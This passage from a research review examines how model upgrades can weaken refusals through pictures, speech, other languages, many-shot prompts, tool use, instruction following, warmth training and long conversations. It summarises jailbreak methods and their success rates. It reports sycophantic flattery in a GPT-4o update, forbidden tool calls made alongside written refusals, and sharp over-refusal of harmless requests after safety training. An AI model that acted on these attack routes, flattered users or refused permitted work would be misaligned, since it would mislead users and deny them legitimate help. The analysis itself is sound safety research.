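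The run-time correction by Liu and colleagues did poorly in the same comparison, with 62.1% of prompts refused and a large loss of general ability. However, Zhang and colleagues applied it at α = 2 in a single layer, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that it works best at α = 1 across all layers and had warned about α = 2.

Safety training on pictures is the most direct remedy. In an early version, *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024), Liu, Nie and colleagues observed that ordinary connecting layers have no safety training and pass risky content to the backbone. They added a second connecting layer to detect signs of risk, extra tokens to mark them, and a classifier for the type and level of danger. This raised LLaVA's average safety score from 6.39 to 8.26 out of 10, with little effect on general performance.

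The timing of safety training also matters. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard, a set of picture-and-text safety examples, into joint training, attacks with pictures succeeded 3.1% of the time, but text-only attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time. When they used it after joint training, both rates fell to 0.7%, but refusals of harmless text requests rose from 19.6% to 73.2%.

The later training also reduced the model's average score on three picture tests from 64.3% to 42.3%. Almost all of the drop came from one test, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would score higher than 2% on a multiple-choice test, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong form. Lee and colleagues recommend merging the parameters of a safety-trained model with those of a more capable one, which they found improves safety with less loss of usefulness.

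Safety training can also make newer models refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites results by Rong and colleagues for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of oversensitivity. It refused 95.0% after training on VLGuard and 64.0% after training on Lou and colleagues' examples with safety reasoning. On a test with only harmful prompts, the VLGuard-trained model would have appeared almost perfectly safe.

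## Speech, other languages, long inputs and tools

Speech, other languages, very long prompts and tools can get past refusals learned from typed English, just as pictures can. Developers often add support for them in new releases. Mismatched generalisation predicts that if safety training has not covered one of these forms, the model will sometimes answer a request in that form that it refuses in typed English. Researchers test this by giving the same model the same request in both forms.

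### Speech

Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed it to a language model, so the model's training to refuse harmful text still applied. Newer models process the sound directly, which makes them faster and preserves the tone of voice. Their safety training may include few spoken requests, because such recordings are hard to collect. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) asked 52 researchers to record harmful requests, and only half agreed to public release of their voices. The paper also surveyed 38 speech models, of which only three came with any safety results for languages other than English.

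Savoldi and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful content in three forms: typed, typed with a meaningless audio clip, and read aloud with a short typed follow-up. In the open models, the share of unsafe or borderline answers generally rose at each step. Adding silence or background noise to a typed request raised that share by up to 20% in Voxtral, an open model. Blank pictures had a similar effect on LLaVA. The test with silence better isolates the effect of adding audio, because the words stay the same. The spoken version also splits the request between voice and text, which could itself affect the answer.

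Other researchers found smaller differences between speech and text. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), openly harmful requests succeeded against GPT-4o 5% of the time when typed and 6% when spoken. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to speech than to text and Qwen2 did the reverse, but both differences were small. According to *VoxSafeBench* (2026), refusal rates for explicitly harmful requests stayed high in audio and rose for Gemini models. Speech seems to weaken refusals mainly in some open models.

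Tone has a fairly small effect. A commanding voice left GPT-4o's rate at 6%. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found a larger effect in Typhoon-audio, an open model that gave unsafe answers to 45.2% of typed requests, 64.0% of those in a neutral voice and 71.8% of those in an angry one. Most of that increase came from the switch to speech. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1.0% of typed requests and 6.9% of those in a neutral voice, but its share of unsafe answers fell from 2.3% to 1.5%, so a missing refusal did not always mean a harmful answer. Tone also affects how often models refuse harmless requests, but not in a consistent direction. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a happy voice raised the rate of these refusals from 65.8% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 and lowered it from 49.8% to 44.5% for Qwen3-Omni.

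Savoldi and colleagues found little or no significant difference between native and non-native English speakers in five of the eight models they tested, although earlier work with synthetic voices had reported strong accent effects. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more harmless but off-topic answers, probably because it misunderstood them. An accent could therefore make the model look safer than it was.

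Sometimes only the sound reveals a problem, such as other people talking in the background of a private conversation. In *VoxSafeBench*, GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but acted on it in only 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% and acted on it in 94.3%. With such cues written into the transcript, a reference model responded safely to almost every item, so a test that uses transcripts would miss this failure.

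### Other languages

Pretraining includes text in many languages, so a model can learn to understand a language that its safety training barely covers. Research from 2024, which *PowerBench* (2026) reviews, found that harmful requests in other languages could get past refusals even when the user was not trying to attack the model. Attackers could deliberately exploit the same weakness by combining a translated request with a jailbreak.

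The gap persists in newer open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models from several families, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, refused on average 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 78.9% in those with a moderate amount and 43.9% in those with little. The models still usually answered harmless requests in languages with little training text, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the lower refusal rate.

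*PowerBench* also describes a 2026 study of four open models and four African languages. The models' internal activity reflected the meaning of harmful prompts in these languages but did not trigger the refusal mechanism learned in English. This is a narrower form of mismatched generalisation than a failure to recognise harm, and researchers found a similar problem with pictures.

Widely spoken languages cause fewer safety problems, though the gap with English does not always disappear. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of requests and estimated the effect on refusals in four models. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 for Chinese. Mistral had both the largest Spanish effect and the lowest refusal rate in English. In the speech and audio tests by Savoldi and colleagues, 5.1% of answers were unsafe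 in English and 10.0% in French, Italian, Spanish and German. Open models accounted for most of the difference. Voxtral's unsafe-answer rate reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate.

*PowerBench* summarises a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that language significantly affected harmful output over several turns but not in single requests. A developer that tests only translated single requests could therefore find no gap between languages and still release a model that is easier to attack in a longer conversation.

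Greater fluency in a language can itself make a model more vulnerable. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the gap as widest in models built around lower-resource languages, such as Sarvam-30B, which specialises in Indian languages. The problem can also appear between releases, as it did when Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse on multilingual safety than its predecessor.

### Long inputs

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. A longer window lets users supply whole books or hundreds of worked examples. Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites research in which performance kept improving as examples were added, up to a million tokens.

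Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now long out of date. A few examples usually had little effect, but the chance of a harmful answer rose steadily as the number of examples grew into the hundreds. If safety training consists mostly of short conversations, it doesn't cover prompts this long. Competing objectives may also contribute, since pretraining strongly favours continuing a pattern.

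The increase follows a power law. Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer after n examples. Its negative logarithm falls roughly as

−ln p ≈ C × n^(−α)

C describes how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and α describes how quickly the model learns from examples. A higher C makes the model safer at any given n, while a higher α makes each increase in n more effective. The following values are invented to show each effect.

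| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | Faster learner: C = 8, α = 0.6 | More refusal training: C = 16, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.5% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 51.7% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 88.2% | 60.7% |

With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs for the same success rate. A context window four times as long would cancel that gain. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, reports that fine-tuning against the attack similarly raised the number of examples needed without changing the scaling law, and that modifying the prompt worked better.

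Schaeffer also notes that learning from harmless examples often follows the same power law. Training that makes a model better at in-context learning may therefore strengthen the attack, unless the developer also teaches the model which patterns not to follow. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, so it was not limited to the first models tested. A direct test of an upgrade would compare a model with its long-context successor, first with the same number of examples and then with the maximum number each can take.

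### Tools

Tools let a model take actions such as searching a database, controlling a browser or transferring money. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and its inputs, and other software carries out the call. Safety training has mostly focused on text answers, so a model may learn to answer a harmful request with "I can't help with that" without learning to withhold a tool call that would fulfill the request.

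*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model controlled a browser, 74% of harmful requests succeeded without any jailbreak. Refusal rates differed widely between models. *SafeArena* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of directly worded harmful web tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B refused almost none.

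In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests, first in conversation, then with tools visible but an instruction to reply in prose, and finally with an instruction to use the tools.

| Harmful requests refused | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
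| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

A system prompt that only described the model as an agent had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, even though the models had instructions to answer in prose. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B looked equally safe in conversation, but when told to act, Llama refused only 9.6% of requests and Gemma refused 78.0%.

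With access to tools, the models could still usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues scored prompts with tools along the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in conversation. When one harmful and one harmless prompt were compared, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But a request had to score as more harmful with tools than in conversation before the models refused it. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation.

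Refusals also broke more easily with tools. The researchers took requests that a model refused both with tools and in conversation, then optimised added text to overcome each refusal. Within 40 steps, they broke all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none in conversation. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 25% and 0%. Judging by the percentages, they probably tested only about a dozen requests per model, but more refusals broke with tools in all seven models tested.

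Rodríguez and colleagues cannot tell which stage of training caused the gap. Safety training may have lacked relevant examples, which would fit mismatched generalisation, but training that rewards a model for completing tool calls could also compete with refusal. The wording differed slightly between settings, and they used an AI judge to score conversations but scored tool use by checking for the relevant calls. The comparison is still much better controlled than one between two separate benchmarks.

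Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had already refused in chat. When five open models received matching requests with tools, they made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of them. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. Command R 7B had the lowest because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. These rates did not track model size, although the figures for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, are uncertain because it made unsafe calls for 28.9% of harmful requests in the main results and 61% in a later experiment.

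Closed models have the problem too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models from different developers on jailbreak scenarios in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls 80% of the time, while the other five did so 21% to 33% of the time. Most of Claude's advantage came from not using tools at all. In interactions with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

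A model could refuse in writing and still attempt a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 interactions, but had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, since the benchmark scores the last message, after tool use has ended. Adding safety instructions to the neutral prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of interactions without forbidden calls from 31% to 73%. These instructions helped every model but did not eliminate the problem in any of them.

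Tools don't make a model less resistant to every attack. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026), an attack worked on GPT-4o 58% of the time when it came from the user and 20% when it arrived in a simulated tool result. That experiment changed the source of the harmful text, while the others changed what the model could do. A developer adding tools needs to test the effects of both changes and examine the model's tool calls as well as its replies.

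### Models that fail to follow the attack

A model can also resist an attack because it lacks a skill the attack depends on, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when it could not read encoded requests. Savoldi and colleagues call such harmless answers "safe by accident". GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in their test, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

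Small models can look safe in unfamiliar languages for the same reason. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models replied to harmful requests when they did not call a tool. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refused 65.5% of the time in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Few of their other replies were harmful, partly because the models could not understand or answer the requests. The four closed models refused every time in both languages.

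In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much skill models keep when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared the scores with those for the plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Ciphers, which disguise the text of a request, caused much of Haiku's loss, and Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku could not.

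These figures describe the quality of answers, not how often the models comply with harmful requests. Both matter to an attacker:

chance of useful harmful help = chance of compliance × chance that the answer is correct and complete

Suppose an old model complies with 40% of disguised requests but answers only 30% of those properly, so it gives useful help 12% of the time. If its successor complies with 25% and answers 80% of those properly, it gives useful help 20% of the time, despite refusing more. The new model therefore looks safer if a test counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, but the old one looks safer if the test requires a complete answer, as *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does.

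Some attacks work better on larger models from the same family. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested an attack that relies on the model's own reasoning and found average success rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher for larger versions. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) found that success rose with size in most families, with Llama 3 as the exception. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest reasoning models best resisted misleading text inserted into their reasoning, largely because it did not distract them from the original harmless question. Comparing models within a family reduces differences in safety training but may not remove them.

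### Models that recognise the attack

Greater understanding can also help a model recognise what a disguised request is for. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) took attacks that had already succeeded and added a plain statement of the user's hidden intent. The attacks then succeeded far less often against Llama and GPT-4.1, but the drop was much smaller for Qwen. Llama and GPT-4.1 could evidently refuse many of these requests once the intent was clear. Qwen often complied anyway, so better recognition alone would not have protected it.

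*Behind the Mask* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B often missed harmful intent hidden in technical language, yet gave coherent and relevant answers. These small models were capable enough to help, but they either couldn't recognize the danger or hadn't been trained enough to act on it.

The largest comparison, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets through persuasion, role-play and similar methods. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and stronger targets resisted better. The success rate fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

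For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, both between 0 and 1, they define the capability gap as

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The median trend across most targets is

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

where ASR is the attack success rate, counting a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds. Take an attacker that scores 62%. The formula predicts success on 51% of requests against a target that scores 50%, but only 9% against one that scores 80%. If the attacker also improves to 80%, its predicted success rises to 31%. A new model may therefore resist yesterday's attackers better and still become vulnerable as new attackers appear.

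Four early models, Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, resisted attacks far better than their capabilities predicted. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 did better because it tended to refuse too much, and Llama 3 8B because it had apparently been trained against attacks. Safety training can thus outweigh capability, and a later release can lose that protection even as the model becomes more capable.

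The trend does not prove that intelligence itself protects a model, because more capable targets are often newer and may have had better safety training. The four attacks also leave out ciphers and many-shot prompts, for which the model's greater skill could help the attacker. Other tests show a weaker relationship with size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to resist better, but the correlation across seven models was not significant (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), which tested harmful tasks mixed with harmless ones, found no consistent benefit from size and concluded that differences in post-training seemed to matter more.

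### Which effect matters more now

For persuasion and role-play in ordinary language, a model's ability to recognize an attack probably matters more than its ability to follow it. Even small models can follow these attacks, so a newer model is little better at following them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found real jailbreaks no more complex than normal conversations, so most attacks by ordinary users are probably of this kind. It also found that newer models gave fewer toxic answers while the number of attempts stayed stable. This trend is an average, however, and Fable 5.1 was probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, the older model.

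Greater skill with ciphers, unfamiliar languages, many-shot prompts or multi-step reasoning can make a model easier to attack through them until its safety training catches up. That seems to have happened for simple disguises in some of the strongest models, since encodings and fixed templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The risk is greater when an upgrade lets a model follow a type of input for the first time, as when a small model learns to decode ciphers or a chatbot becomes fluent in another language.

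Developers can test for this risk by giving both models harmless questions in the same disguise or language as the attacks. If only the new model can answer them, the old model's low attack success rate was partly due to its inability to handle such prompts, and the new model has to refuse attacks that the old one could not follow.

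## Obedience, warmth and agreeable conversation

Wei and colleagues exploited competing objectives, the conflict between helping and refusing, in finished models. A developer can intensify this conflict in a new release by rewarding obedience or a pleasant manner more strongly than before.

### How one reward outweighs another

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each answer on several things at once during reinforcement learning, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the finished model. The simplest way to combine two of them is a weighted sum:

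reward = w_h × h + w_s × s

h and s are the same helpfulness and safety scores as before, and w_h and w_s are their weights. The table uses invented scores for a borderline request and a plainly harmful one, with w_s set to 1 throughout.

| Answer | h | s | Reward if w_h = 0.5 | Reward if w_h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline request, detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Borderline request, cautious answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
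| Harmful request, detailed answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

When the helpfulness weight doubles to 1, the detailed answer ranks above the cautious one on the borderline request, a switch that happens at 0.8. On the harmful request, refusal ranks first until the weight reaches 1.25, so a developer that tested only plainly harmful requests would miss the switch. An attacker would benefit from it, because jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request look like a borderline one.

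OpenAI's newer safety training multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, which protects the plain refusals. But on the borderline request, the detailed answer would score 0.45 and the cautious one 0.36, so multiplying the scores doesn't remove the conflict if the safety score is lenient.

Training also affects behavior beyond the rewarded examples. A model that learns to please people who ask harmless questions may become more compliant with everyone. In experiments, the size of this effect differs between obedience, warmth and agreeableness.

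### Following instructions more closely

The idea that better instruction following makes a model easier to misuse goes back at least to 2023. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Each model continued about 1,200 harmless text fragments 25 times each. The toxicity of the worst continuation of each fragment was scored from 0 to 1, and these scores were averaged. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-4 was slightly less toxic than GPT-3.5 (0.11 against 0.13). When the instructions told the models to ignore content policy and be rude, GPT-4 was more toxic (0.91 against 0.76).

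Under those instructions, both models produced something toxic for nearly every fragment (100% and 99%), so the upgrade mainly made the worst outputs more extreme. A second experiment left more room for the models to differ. They had to agree or disagree with stereotypes about social groups, first under a system prompt that permitted offensive content and then under one that told them to be biased against a particular group. Switching to the second prompt raised the rate of agreement by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4.

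Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that GPT-4 did worse because it follows instructions more precisely. This fits their finding that, among 33 hostile system prompts, direct orders worked better on average than role-play. They also mention a concern that system messages had little effect on GPT-3.5, which would have made it look robust because it ignored the attack. But they didn't measure instruction following separately, and rude or biased text is very different from instructions for a weapon. Other attacks from the same period were less effective on GPT-4. For example, the role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

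In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 as a model that follows instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, but published no safety report for it. SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, compared it with GPT-4o in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). The company built a chatbot for an imaginary financial firm, wrote a long system prompt full of security rules, and ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories. GPT-4o completed about 9% of requests outside the chatbot's intended use, and GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30%.

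With the old system prompt unchanged, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o according to the summary of SplxAI's report, and three times as many according to the main text. Small edits based on OpenAI's advice for the new model didn't help. SplxAI then rewrote the prompt from scratch, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. The model itself hadn't changed, so a large part of the loss came from the mismatch between the old prompt and the new model. SplxAI did not run the rewritten prompt on GPT-4o, so it is unknown how the two models compare with it.

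A company that switches models without changing its prompt still loses some resistance to adversarial prompts. One of the testers said in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* that his team took four to five hours to write an effective prompt. Companies without security staff may well keep the prompt they have.

SplxAI attributes the gap to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally. It says GPT-4o infers what a financial chatbot shouldn't do, while GPT-4.1 needs to be told, and nobody can list everything that is off limits. But the original prompt already included an explicit rule to decline unrelated questions, with an example. A strictly literal model should have obeyed that rule, so the explanation doesn't fully fit. The rewritten prompt repeated its rules at the end and supplied sample refusals, so layout and repetition could have mattered as much as explicit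 wording.

Many of the failures were also harmless in themselves. SplxAI's examples include coding, trivia and unit conversion. A bank wouldn't want its chatbot to do these things, but safety training has no reason to prevent them. The tests measure a company's control over its chatbot more than the model's refusal of dangerous requests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were prone to cooperate with misuse in safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. That problem therefore predates the more literal GPT-4.1.

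Later releases don't show a consistent relationship between instruction following and jailbreak resistance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed instructions better than its predecessor but broke content policy more often. GPT-5.1 Instant also followed instructions better than its predecessor, and it resisted jailbreaks far better. A model that follows instructions more closely also responds more to safety rules in its system prompt, as the rewritten SplxAI prompt showed. Whether obedience helps the attacker or the defender probably depends on whose instructions the model is trained to put first.

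### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment on warmth, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. They told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

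The warm models made more factual mistakes on all four tests.

| Test | Average rise in error rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The average effect was 7.4 points, rising to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The paper's summary gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, which must include harder conditions than the plain questions in the table.

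Almost any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm style therefore seems to have caused the mistakes, though warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The control is also weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold training needed a lower learning rate to stay stable. When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training to make the three models warm, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently.

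The warm and original models refused plainly harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates. This is the study's only direct evidence about refusals of dangerous requests, and it does not support the idea that warmth weakens them.

It's also a lenient test of that idea, because the training protected refusals in two ways. First, the researchers sorted the conversations into six types, including refusals, and sampled equally from each to preserve the models' ability to refuse. This gave them roughly 270 conversations with refusals. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, 10 to 50 safety examples were sometimes enough to restore lost refusals. Second, the researchers trained the four open models at a learning rate of 0.00001, well below the rate at which harmless data did the most damage in other researchers' experiments.

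AdvBench is also limited here because its requests are openly harmful, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not disguise them or argue for them. Under the weighted sum above, these are the last requests a model would stop refusing. The disinformation test is closer to a borderline case, since a refusal counted as a correct answer and the warm models still did worse. But the study included no jailbreaks, so it cannot show whether a warm model is easier to attack.

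### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. After seeing this behavior, the company changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

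The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In the earlier example, adding a signal for user approval can reverse the result without anyone lowering the weight on safety. With a helpfulness weight of 0.5, the cautious answer wins by 1.10 to 0.95. If the approval signal also has a weight of 0.5, and users rate the detailed answer 0.9 and the cautious one 0.3, the detailed answer wins by 1.40 to 1.25. The safety weight is still 1, but its share of the total weight has fallen from two thirds to a half.

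OpenAI's tests missed the problem for reasons that would apply to other traits. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users seeking direct harm, and its trial with a small number of real users relied partly on the same kind of approval that had distorted the training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

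This is the clearest documented case of a new reward outweighing an older one in a released model. The case concerns agreement, and OpenAI published no figures on whether the update made the model refuse fewer harmful requests or made it easier to jailbreak. The same mechanism could also weaken refusals, since users are likely to give them a thumbs-down, but this case doesn't show that it did.

### What happens over many turns

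A model that is pleasant to talk to invites longer conversations, in which developers have found their safeguards less dependable. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI was writing about people in distress, who aren't trying to defeat the model.

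Small risks add up over many replies, just as they do over repeated attack attempts, so a long conversation can contain more failures even if the model's safeguards don't weaken. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers have to measure the share of safe replies at each point in the conversation.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternatives at each turn, and the researchers followed every branch. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, judged every reply.

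| Share of safe replies | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall in safe replies comes early. Llama's share of safe replies to the medical request fell to 43% after five further replies and to 22% after all 50. If the remaining safe conversations had kept failing at the early pace, only about 0.02% would have been safe at the end (0.43¹⁰). Either the models sometimes recovered or some conversations were much more resistant than others.

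In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis examined, the assistant's replies kept getting worse even though the simulated user did not become more openly hostile. Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages as safe over time. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make later ones more likely. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model writes the bad examples itself.

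Several things could still exaggerate the decline. A message that looks harmless alone may continue a harmful request, and a long hostile conversation may make Llama Guard more likely to label a reply unsafe. Salmani and Lewis used one judge and only two requests. They also can't separate the effect of length from that of persistence, because they didn't test a harmful request that came after 50 harmless turns.

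Other tests found declines without such a determined attacker. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical ethics in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine fell below 4.0, which is consistent with specialist training having weakened their refusals. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested conversations with children, found that small models such as Llama 3.2 3B declined on most measures over several turns. Emotional support and boundary-setting often declined more than content safety. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more stable.

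Longer conversations do not necessarily make a model perform worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of length depended on the model and the kind of conversation, and that one model, Phi-4, became more accurate in longer conversations. The study measured factual accuracy instead of refusals.

OpenAI has reported improvements, but its figures are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's statement that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but gave no starting rates. A rate above 95% can't improve by 50%, so the newer tests must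 be harder or measure something else.

Part of the 2026 work addresses risks that build up across separate conversations. A dedicated model writes short notes on serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them later. OpenAI reports that the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Because the notes cover users at risk and possible violence, they may do little against an attacker who patiently works towards getting help with, say, a cyberattack. OpenAI lists cybersecurity as an area it may explore in future.

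### Persuasion and personality

In Franco's tests, persuasion attacks worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Being easy to persuade is a plausible link between an agreeable manner and successful attacks, because a model that accepts a user's false claim about the capital of France might also accept a user's false claim to be a doctor.

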